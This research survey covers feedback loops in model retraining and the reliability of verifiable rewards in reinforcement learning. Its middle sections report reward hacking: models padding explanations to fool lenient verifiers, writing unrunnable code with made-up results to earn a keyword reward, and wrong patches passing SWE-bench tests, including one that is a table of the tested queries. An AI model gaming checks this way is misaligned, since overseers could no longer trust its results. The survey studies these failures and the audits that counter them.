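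Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem its standard mathematical form. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. The *distribution map* D gives, for every model θ, the distribution of data D(θ) that results from deploying that model. Let ℓ(*z*; θ) be the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a data point *z*. Retraining, which the paper formalizes as *repeated risk minimization*, picks

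θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(*z*; θ), for *z* drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it produces. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

Developers can check whether a model is stable by deploying it, training another on the resulting data and seeing whether the second does better on the same data. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out that optimality is harder to certify, because data from one model generally don't show how people would respond to another.

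### A stable model can be the worst one

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem whose only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. The same formula fits a bus company that can run up to 10 services an hour. Frequent services attract passengers, so when the company runs θ services an hour, each earns 0.75θ. The total cost is θ²/2. The company regularly recalculates its timetable, treating the latest earnings per service, *z*, as fixed. It therefore expects a profit of θ*z* − θ²/2, which is highest when θ = *z*.

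With 8 services, each earns 6 and the profit is 16. At those earnings, cutting back to 6 services should raise the profit to 18. But the cut drives passengers away, earnings per service fall to 4.5, and the profit drops to 9. Based on the new data, 4.5 services looks best, and the cuts continue towards zero. At zero, the company sees no reason in the data to add a service, although 10 services would make a profit of 25.

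Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition under which retraining like this converges. Suppose a unit change in the model shifts the data by at most ε, a unit change in the data shifts the slope of the loss by at most β, and the loss has a curvature of at least γ. Retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model. For the bus company the ratio is 0.75, so retraining is guaranteed to converge, even though it converges to the company's worst timetable.

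The paper also shows that stable and optimal models are at most 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. The two are therefore close when models barely affect the data. For the bus company, however, the bound is 15 services, which exceeds the whole range of choices.

### Retraining that never settles

When people's responses change abruptly, there may be no stable model. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a small change in the prediction can have a large effect on the outcome. In an extreme case, based on an example by Perdomo and colleagues, all students are alike and the model makes a single prediction θ between 0 and 1. If θ is at most ½, the school helps everyone and they all graduate. If θ is higher, nobody gets help and nobody graduates. The loss is the squared difference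 between prediction and outcome.

Suppose the first prediction is 0.3. Everyone graduates, so retraining raises the prediction to 1. The school then withdraws its help and nobody graduates, so retraining lowers the prediction to 0. Help returns, everyone graduates, and the prediction goes back to 1, so it alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Each new model fits the previous round's data perfectly but is completely wrong about the outcomes that follow its own deployment. The optimal prediction is ½, with a loss of ¼, but retraining would move away from it.

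Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that a mixture of models can be stable even here. They use a *no-regret* algorithm. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model on the same data, and a no-regret algorithm's average regret per round approaches zero. After *T* rounds, the developers keep all *T* models and pick one at random for each new case. If the algorithm's regret is at most *R*, no single model can beat the mixture by more than *R*/*T* in expected loss on the data the mixture produces.

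The proof compares the deployed models with any fixed alternative. On the data that arrived, the deployed models' total loss exceeds the alternative's by at most *R*. Each data point is a random draw from the distribution that the current model produces, so the observed difference in loss equals the expected difference on average. Dividing by *T* gives the result. The proof requires a fixed limit on the losses, but it needs no assumption about how people respond, because no-regret algorithms already work against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data.

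The school can get such a mixture by retraining on all past years instead of only the latest. The prediction is then the share of earlier year groups that graduated. After the initial 0.3, it goes 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½ and so on. A standard regret bound implies that after 10,000 rounds, no fixed prediction can beat the mixture by more than about 0.001.

Earlier convergence results required people's responses to change smoothly and only weakly with the model. The new theorem still applies if people respond to the whole history of models, as listeners may respond to years of music recommendations. In that case, though, the guarantee covers the sequence of models that the developers deployed.

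### Stability without good outcomes

Predictive accuracy is only a proxy for what the school wants. The school's mixture has an average loss close to ¼, the lowest that any model can achieve. But its prediction alternates each year between ½ and slightly more, so the students in every other year get no help and fail. A model that always predicted 0 would have the highest possible loss, but every student would graduate.

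The bus company does badly even by its own measure. If it averages earnings over all past rounds, it cuts services more slowly, but still goes from 8 to about 0.65 after 10,000 rounds. The theorem still holds, because it compares the company's profit with what another timetable would have made at the *same* earnings per service. Regret had the same weakness when the casino owner adjusted the payouts to the gambler. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can have the highest possible performative risk, and leave open which conditions would rule this out.

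A performatively optimal model may achieve a lower loss partly by changing how people behave. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, and distinguish it from *learning*, which fits the model to people as they are. In a version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, teachers' expectations influence exam results, and without any predictions 60% of one group of pupils would pass and 40% of another. The stable model predicts pass rates of 64% and 36%, and the actual rates match. The optimal model predicts 75% and 25%, which changes the actual rates to 67.5% and 32.5%, so the weaker group does worse than under the stable model. The optimal model's predictions are too extreme, but its average squared error is slightly lower because the results have become less random.

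### Searching for the best model

To find its most profitable timetable, the bus company has to try timetables that look worse in its latest data. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) treats this as a bandit problem in which every model is an option. Its measure, *performative regret*, compares each deployed model with the performatively optimal one, so it includes the model's effect on people. If retraining settles on a stable model that isn't optimal, this regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

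Deploying a model provides more information than bandit feedback, because developers can use the resulting data to calculate any other model's loss on that data. They are uncertain only about how the data would shift if they deployed that other model. Suppose the company knows that adding or removing one service changes earnings per service by at most 0.75. After making a profit of 16 with 8 services, it can rule out every timetable with fewer than 1.6 services, because even the most favourable response would yield a profit of less than 16. It can't rule out 10 services, which might make as much as 25, so it has a reason to try them.

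The algorithm by Jagadeesan and colleagues eliminates models in a similar way. Its regret over *T* rounds is at most of the order of

√*T* + *T*^((*d*+1)/(*d*+2)) · (*L*ε)^(*d*/(*d*+2)),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here *d* is a dimension that reflects how many nearly optimal models the algorithm must tell apart. If people don't respond to the model, ε is zero and only the first term remains. Otherwise, the power of *T* in the second term is about 460 over 10,000 rounds when *d* is 1, but about 4,600 when *d* is 10.

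The method requires a known limit on how fast the data can shift, so it doesn't apply to the school, where outcomes jump at the cutoff. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which may not be true. For example, if a bus company restores its old timetable, its former passengers may not return because they have bought cars.

### When plain retraining finds a real signal

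Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more favourable account of ordinary retraining. Suppose the average outcome for an item *x* is

α*f*\*(*x*) + β*f*(*x*),

where *f* is the deployed model's prediction and *f*\* is a *stable signal* that doesn't depend on the model. For a video, *f*\* could be its quality and *f* its predicted watch time, which affects how prominently the platform displays it. The developers minimize squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, a form of *regularization*. The best prediction is then the average outcome divided by 1 + δ, so each round of retraining gives

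*f*ₜ₊₁ = (α*f*\* + β*f*ₜ) / (1 + δ).

The only fixed point is α*f*\*/(1 + δ − β), and each round multiplies the distance from it by β/(1 + δ).

With a signal strength α of 0.2, feedback β of 0.7 and no penalty, the initial error is multiplied by 0.7 each round, so less than 3% of it remains after ten rounds. Suppose video A has a quality of 10 and video B a quality of 5, but the first model predicts 0 for A and 10 for B. The table gives the later predictions, with A's first.

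| Rounds of retraining | β = 0.7, no penalty | β = 1.2, no penalty | β = 1.2, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| 1 | 2.0 and 8.0 | 2.0 and 13.0 | 1.3 and 8.7 |
| 4 | 5.1 and 4.9 | 10.7 and 26.1 | 3.9 and 6.1 |
| 7 | 6.1 and 3.9 | 25.8 and 48.7 | 5.3 and 4.7 |
| 10 | 6.5 and 3.5 | 51.9 and 87.9 | 6.0 and 4.0 |

With feedback of 0.7, the better video overtakes B in the fourth round. With feedback of 1.2, both predictions grow without limit and B stays ahead. Any penalty δ above 0.2 restores convergence. With a penalty of 0.5, the predictions approach 6.67 and 3.33, while the actual watch times approach 10 and 5. The predictions rank the videos correctly but are too low, so Hardt claims only that retraining recovers the direction of the signal.

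Without a penalty, a stable model still exists when feedback is 1.2, and it predicts −10 for A and −5 for B. Negative values make sense if the scores are relative to some average. The model's predictions are correct on average, but it ranks the videos in reverse order of quality.

Developers may not have to wait for convergence. In the first column of the table, A's prediction rises by 2 in the first round and by 1.4 in the second. The ratio of these changes, 0.7, gives the feedback, and subtracting the feedback from the outcome gives the signal. This method is exact only with unlimited data and a response that stays the same from round to round.

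The ranking can fail if feedback differs between items. If β is 0.7 for A but 0.9 for B, B's prediction settles at 10 and A's at 6.67. β might be higher for B because people watch almost anything of its kind when a platform promotes it. The stable signal includes everything about the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, so it may reflect a misleading thumbnail as well as quality.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

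Hardt's proof holds when a model changes how often each kind of item appears in the data, as long as no kind disappears. Lending violates this condition, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the bank underestimates how likely a group is to repay and refuses everyone in it, the mistake persists, as it did for the greedy learner that never retried a good option.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can move a model as far from the right answer as its parameters allow, even if people don't change their behavior in response to the model. In the paper's example, a bank uses a model to choose among loan applicants who would all repay. The model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and some maximum. It gives 10% of applicants a score of θ and the other 90% a score of −θ,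 and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0. With complete data, the best θ is 0, and everyone gets a loan. But if θ starts above 0, the bank lends only to the 10%. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the logistic curve converts the other applicants' scores into a repayment probability of about 5%, even though they would all repay.

Testing the model on past borrowers would not expose this error. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites evidence that evaluations on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate lending algorithms are for all applicants.

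Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious remedy in which the bank sets a range of plausible repayment probabilities for each refused applicant and minimizes an upper limit on the loss. The error depends on the width of these ranges and the number of people refused. In lending experiments, the method closely matched retraining with complete repayment records. Like other pessimistic methods, it limits the damage, but the bank still does not learn whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

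An optimistic method can learn about uncertain options by trying them, though some may turn out badly. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) used a large company's records to compare recruiters with two models that choose whom to interview. One model selected applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other, an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, also favoured applicants whose chances were uncertain.

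| Who chooses | Estimated share of interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Highest prediction | 32% | 4.2% |
| Upper confidence bound | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring model's hiring rate was about five percentage points lower than the greedy model's but still much higher than the recruiters', and it gathered data on groups that the company had rarely interviewed. These rates are estimates, because the company never learned how the applicants it had turned away would have done. Being hired is also a proxy for being good at the job.

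Police patrols create a related problem, because officers discover crimes only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models an officer who visits one of two districts each day, with probabilities proportional to the crimes on record. Each crime the officer discovers adds to that district's record. If visits reveal a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the second district's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%, whereas patrols in proportion to crime would give it 52%. If the two rates are equal, the final split depends on the initial records and chance discoveries early on.

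The method goes wrong because, unlike UCB1, it doesn't divide the number of crimes by the number of visits. With such similar crime rates, the runaway effect is extremely slow. By a rough calculation, if each district starts with 100 recorded crimes, the quieter one still gets about 30% of patrols after the other has a million crimes on record. The effect was much faster in simulations by Ensign and colleagues based on Oakland data, in which crime rates differed more and old records gradually dropped out. Patrols converged on one district within 1,000 days, although its crime rate justified only 56.7% of them.

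Their remedy is to discard discovered crimes at random, with a probability equal to the district's share of patrols. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the police discard 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other. New records then accumulate in proportion to the true crime rates, and in simulations the patrols settled near the correct split. Including crimes that residents report reduces the original bias but doesn't remove it. The remedy assumes that both patrols and residents record crime at its true rate. If people in one district rarely call the police, the records will still be wrong.

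### Training on a model's own text

Language models can also lose rare words and facts by training repeatedly on their own text, which ends up on the web and in later training sets. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the risk with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times and then loads it to match the results. There is a 16% chance that the rolls include no 2, in which case the loaded die can never produce one.

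Fresh data counteract this loss. In Hardt's idealized version, which ignores sampling error, a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest comes from people. Each round then multiplies the model's error by λ, so even if 90% of the text is synthetic, only 12% of the initial error remains after 20 rounds. If developers keep all the old synthetic text and add new data in the same proportions, the error shrinks much more slowly. After *t* rounds it is roughly proportional to *t*^(−0.1), so about half of it remains after 1,000 rounds.

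Other theoretical results are less encouraging. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model's generalization from improving. Developers can try to remove synthetic text with data cleaning and watermarks, but *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) proves that these measures work in some settings and fail in others.

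## Are verifiable rewards ground truth or a frozen proxy?

A language model that trains on its own text needs outside information to correct its mistakes. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier supplies some of that information by checking each new answer. Researchers are only partly justified in treating its reward as the truth, as they often do.

### One training step

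A training step starts with a problem for which the model writes several answers. The verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

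Rewards from an exact verifier are real bandit feedback, so a model that favours a faulty method for adding fractions will use it, get wrong answers and learn to use it less.

Training with verifiable rewards has produced large gains in mathematics and programming. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a 7-billion-parameter model that went from 4.8% to 75.9% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. But not all such gains come from the verifier. Random rewards raised another model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards, possibly because the model had already seen many of the problems. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) avoided this difficulty by training models on newly generated decimal sums, and an exact verifier raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

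RLVR therefore provides ground truth only for the property that the verifier tests, because each reward is a fresh measurement of that property. The verifier is a frozen proxy for everything else, and more sampling exposes more of its errors, as with a frozen reward model.

### What each kind of verifier leaves out

A proof checker comes closest to ground truth. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a formal proof. As *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains, the kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement expresses the intended problem. Whoever translates the problem may omit a condition, or write "natural number" where the original has "integer". The conditions may also contradict each other, and then any conclusion follows. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about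 the zeros of the Fresnel integrals that looked faithful when translated back into ordinary mathematics, but a review of the proof showed that two of the statement's conditions could not both hold.

*Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested these limits by planting errors in formal models of games. Its Lean-based procedure rejected all 12 invalid proofs, and a separate audit flagged all six statements that were true only because nothing could satisfy their conditions. Neither check caught errors in how the models stated the game rules, or theorems about the wrong goal.

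Similar problems arise in research mathematics. For *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), the researchers had an AI agent spend several hours looking for contradictions in their formal proof and its sources. The agent found a published statement that was false, although the researchers had formalized it correctly, and a formal statement that did not match its published source.

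Answer matching compares the model's final answer with a stored one. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based matchers accept are correct, but the matchers accept only 86–93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35–58% of correct answers. Matchers usually reject a correct answer because its format is unexpected, such as "0.5" where the stored answer is "1/2". One matcher also accepted wrong answers that were off by one whenever the stored number was 10,000 or more. Matchers don't check the reasoning either, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a valid derivation.

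Unit tests, which run a program on selected inputs, more often err by accepting wrong answers. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. A second function, `urlize()`, needed a matching change, but the tests never ran it, so a patch that changed only `escape()` passed every test.

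Rubrics leave the most room for error, because a language model has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit, and counted a new credit as wrong if three stronger models all rejected it.

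| Grader | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The most common error, about a third of all wrong credits, was accepting an answer that did only one of two things a criterion required. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

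A better grader can't correct a rubric that omits something important. Even when the model was trained with the strong grader, judges who used no rubric usually preferred the original model's answers. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### How many SWE-bench Verified tasks accept wrong patches?

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real projects. Each task has a bug description, a set of tests and a reference patch that fixes the bug. For *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write incorrect patches for 49 of the tasks and ran the tests on them. The first version of the paper reported that wrong patches passed the tests on 14 tasks, or about 28.5%, and other papers still cite this figure. Rajan later compared them with the reference patches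 and found that, for three of the 14 tasks, only correct fixes had passed. The revised figure is 11 tasks, or 22.4%.

The rate depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as wrong. A stronger model passed the tests with a wrong patch on about 58% of tasks when it saw 30 lines of the reference patch, and on 32% when it didn't. The original attacker's rate falls to 16.3% if we count only patches that a human reader labelled as cheating, and to 8.2% if we count only patches that fail on inputs mentioned in the bug description. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for all 500 tasks.

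A successful attack shows what the tests permit, but models may submit something different when they are trying to solve the task. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor took patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests and wrote new tests to find inputs on which they behaved differently from the reference. The audit overturned 26.8% of the passing results. But some differences from a reference patch are harmless. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the benchmark's tests and found that, on 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the reference patch. After the project revised or removed those tests, the stronger set still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before.

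The rate can be much lower on newer benchmarks. On DeepSWE 1.1, Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed only 12 as wrong. That count is a lower bound, since it includes a patch only if the patch violated a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed it was wrong.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Suppose a verifier errs at random, accepting a wrong answer with probability *p* and rejecting a correct one with probability *q*. A wrong answer then earns *p* on average and a correct one earns 1 − *q*. GRPO compares answers within a group, so the learning signal depends on the difference, 1 − *p* − *q*. If *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.2, the signal is about 70% of its full strength. Training is slower but still favours correct answers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions reduced final accuracy only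 from 75.9% to 72.0%. However, another model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

The calculation fails when the errors depend on something the model can control. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. Accuracy levelled off at about 64% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 86% under an exact verifier. To earn the "python" reward, the models wrote code they could not run and made up a result, rather than adding the word to their usual answers. "Certainly!" reduced accuracy less because the models followed it with their ordinary working.

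The verifier's overall error rate poorly predicted how much damage it did. When a verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number, accuracy levelled off. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because it steadily pushed the model's answers in that direction.

Models can often still learn when a verifier rejects correct answers. When one verifier rejected every answer in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic still improved.

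### An experiment with an exactly known true reward

In most studies of verifier errors, the "true" reward is itself a larger test suite or a stronger model. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. The task uses *gates*, sets of rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each gate's decision depends on ten features, such as the agent's role and the destination of its data. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for the program to find every smallest set of features that is enough to determine a decision.

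A language model has to explain a gate's decision by citing the features responsible. Apart from small penalties, its true reward is the harmonic mean of the share of cited features that matter and the share of necessary features that it cites. If three features matter and the model cites exactly those, the reward is 1. If it cites those three and five others, the shares are 3/8 and 1, and the reward is 0.55.

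The team degraded this exact verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. Every run started at a true reward of 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from two random seeds.

| Verifier | What it gets wrong | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Asks whether the cited features fix the decision, ignores superfluous ones | 0.667, 0.639 |
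| Recall only | Asks whether the necessary features are present, ignores superfluous ones | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks "allow" or "block", ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature at random | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | The same | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
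| Language-model judge | Relies on a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, because an explanation that cites nearly every feature is almost always sufficient. Recall-only training also led to padding. Arunkumar and colleagues call such verifiers *optimistic* because on average they score explanations above their true reward.

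The outcome-only verifier did harm in a different way. Almost every answer stated the right decision and so earned a reward of 1. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the answers in each group had the same reward, so the model learned nothing. Random noise kept some learning signal in every step but weakened it. With 5% noise, the result was close to that of exact training, while with 15% and 30% the model ended below its starting point.

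The last three verifiers did little or no harm because they usually ranked explanations correctly, even when their scores were wrong. GRPO and similar methods compare answers within a group, so an error that lowers every score equally has no effect.

This suggests testing a verifier before training by measuring how often it ranks the worse of two explanations higher. The outcome-only verifier did so 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the sufficiency verifier did so 21% of the time. In the original runs, damage was roughly proportional to this error rate multiplied by the share of steps that provided any learning signal. When this product was the same, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones.

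The size of the loss did not replicate. In the original runs, the sufficiency verifier reduced true reward by 0.218 relative to exact training. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the reduction was between 0.017 and 0.096. All ten runs showed a loss, but only seven of the losses exceeded two standard errors. The team tested several explanations for the smaller losses, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for them. They trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems.

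### When leaky tests do little damage

Errors in real test suites don't always matter to training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same short Python tasks, one with about three tests per task and the other with about 100 different tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two models' pass rates on new tasks differed by only 0.20 points. Zhang estimates that this difference is likely no more than 0.75 points.

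About half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. But the share of such programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same ones, so the model apparently never learned a general trick for passing weak tests. Zhang limits this conclusion to small models and short training runs.

Other models do learn such tricks. In *Countdown-Code*, models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the examples in an earlier training stage showed cheating, and reinforcement learning then amplified the behavior.

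Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer an explanation for these different outcomes in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that also accepted certain wrong answers. Because a model uses the same parameters for every problem, rewarding a wrong answer on one problem tends to make it more likely on the others, and rejecting it tends to make it less likely. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts on only one problem is therefore likely to fade, while one that it accepts on every problem can spread.

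Li and colleagues then compared two repairs to a verifier with both kinds of error, each removing the same number of errors. One removed a single wrong answer that the verifier accepted for every problem, and the other removed a different wrong answer for each problem. At the ordinary learning rate, the first repair led to 98.7% accuracy and the second to 90.9%. At three times that rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The verifier's own score was at least 0.973 in every case, so it did not show which repair had worked.

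Most of the 38-point gap seems to come from shared parameters, but little of the 8-point gap does. The model has only 101,706 parameters, and each answer is two digits long. Zhang's leaky tests differ from task to task, which fits the shared-parameter explanation, but nobody has tested that explanation on a full-sized language model.

### More samples cannot expose a fixed error

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that no one can tell from the training record which accepted answers are wrong. Their proof, like Everitt and colleagues' proof about corrupted rewards, compares two worlds with identical rewards, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The training logs look the same in both, so a test for wrong answers that raises an alarm in the second world must raise one equally often in the first, however many answers the model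 samples.

The result assumes that nobody has any other information about correctness. In practice, a person can read the code, and a language model may contain information about correctness that its verifier doesn't test. Mahmoud and colleagues found a useful warning sign in the model's own probabilities. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the model without the rubric. This gap narrowed during training and stopped narrowing around when quality peaked, while the weak grader's score kept rising almost to the end.

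A more direct remedy is to check some of the accepted answers. In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning. Before GRPO training, the model had seen examples of both honest and cheating answers. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

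The team then added audits that checked whether accepted answers were correct. Their method makes audited errors less likely without changing how fast total acceptance grows. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so the probability that errors lose goes to correct answers. Accuracy reached 97.2% with audits of all accepted answers and 95.2% with audits of a random quarter. Partial audits may work less well on real code, where a test suite can have many unrelated gaps and auditing one gives little information about the others.

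Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler version of this remedy, replacing the faulty verifier with an exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact verifier every tenth step was enough to prevent accuracy from levelling off too early, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it every second step.

### Repairing the verifier

People who maintain a verifier look for wrong answers that pass and correct answers that fail, then change the tests. This forms a second, slower feedback loop around the model's training. Between changes, the verifier is frozen, like the reward model in each round of iterated RLHF.

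Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a large repair of this kind in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in a widely used programming benchmark, with the help of 23 engineers who worked for 404 hours. To check that each revised description was complete, a second engineer solved the task from the text alone.

Rajan then attacked 100 of the 642 tasks in the new version, once with access to the tests and once without. On 23 tasks, a wrong patch passed. One wrong patch, for a task about rewriting database queries, was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. For each of the 23 tasks, Rajan wrote a new test that the reference patch passes and the wrong patch fails. Only language models judged which patches were wrong, so some of these judgments may be mistaken.

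Repairs to the tests also need checking. In an earlier trial by Rajan, a language model wrote tests to block known wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified. Of 105 tests with a clear result, 65 rejected the reference patch. A second language model, which read the tests without running them, classified seven of eight weak tasks as now secure. Running the tests confirmed this for only one. Better methods have since produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in a public training set.

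Audits can show which test suites most need repair. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count closely predicted which tasks would later reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of those rewards, according to Gupta and Joshi.

A repaired verifier may also have weaknesses that the previous search did not find. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted wrong answers containing certain words or symbols. Training the judge further on these examples cut its false acceptances during RLVR from an average of 655 to 42. A new search found other words and symbols that fooled judges repaired this way 9–31% of the time.

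One way of searching for flaws in a grader can miss flaws that another finds. Rajan gave an AI agent an hour per task to cheat the graders of a scientific benchmark, and it failed on all 61 tasks that it finished. A simpler method corrupted correct outputs in known ways, for example by rescaling the numbers or shuffling the rows. Five of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong results, and one of those five gave full marks when the main answers were missing.

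## Training on the reactions of live users

A test suite can show that a program works, but not that it is what the programmer wanted. Companies with many users can measure this more directly from how people react to a model's output, and can train the model on those reactions. This is closer to a literal bandit than anything else in commercial AI, because each reaction concerns only the output that the user saw. Cursor, a code editor company, has trained two of its models this way.

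### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type or move the cursor. The programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. In bandit terms, the context is the code on the screen, and the options are to show one of the possible suggestions or to show nothing.

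In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

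The training method correctly estimates how to improve the model only if the current version made the suggestions in the training data. After each update, Cursor therefore releases the new version to users and collects fresh data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. If programmers had accepted 250 of 1,000 suggestions from the old model, for example, rejections would have fallen from 750 to about 540.

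If Tab overrates a suggestion, programmers reject it and training makes it less likely. Underestimates are harder to correct, as they were for the greedy learner, because when Tab shows nothing, nobody finds out whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion. Tab chooses partly at random, so it still shows some doubtful suggestions, but less often as training makes them less likely.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

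Composer is Cursor's model for longer tasks, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, but it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. In March 2026, the company described an additional stage that uses real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the cycle:

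1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. It runs the new version on a set of evaluations, including its own CursorBench, to look for regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

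A cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the training data come from the version that Cursor is updating. Jackson and colleagues warn that with older data, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

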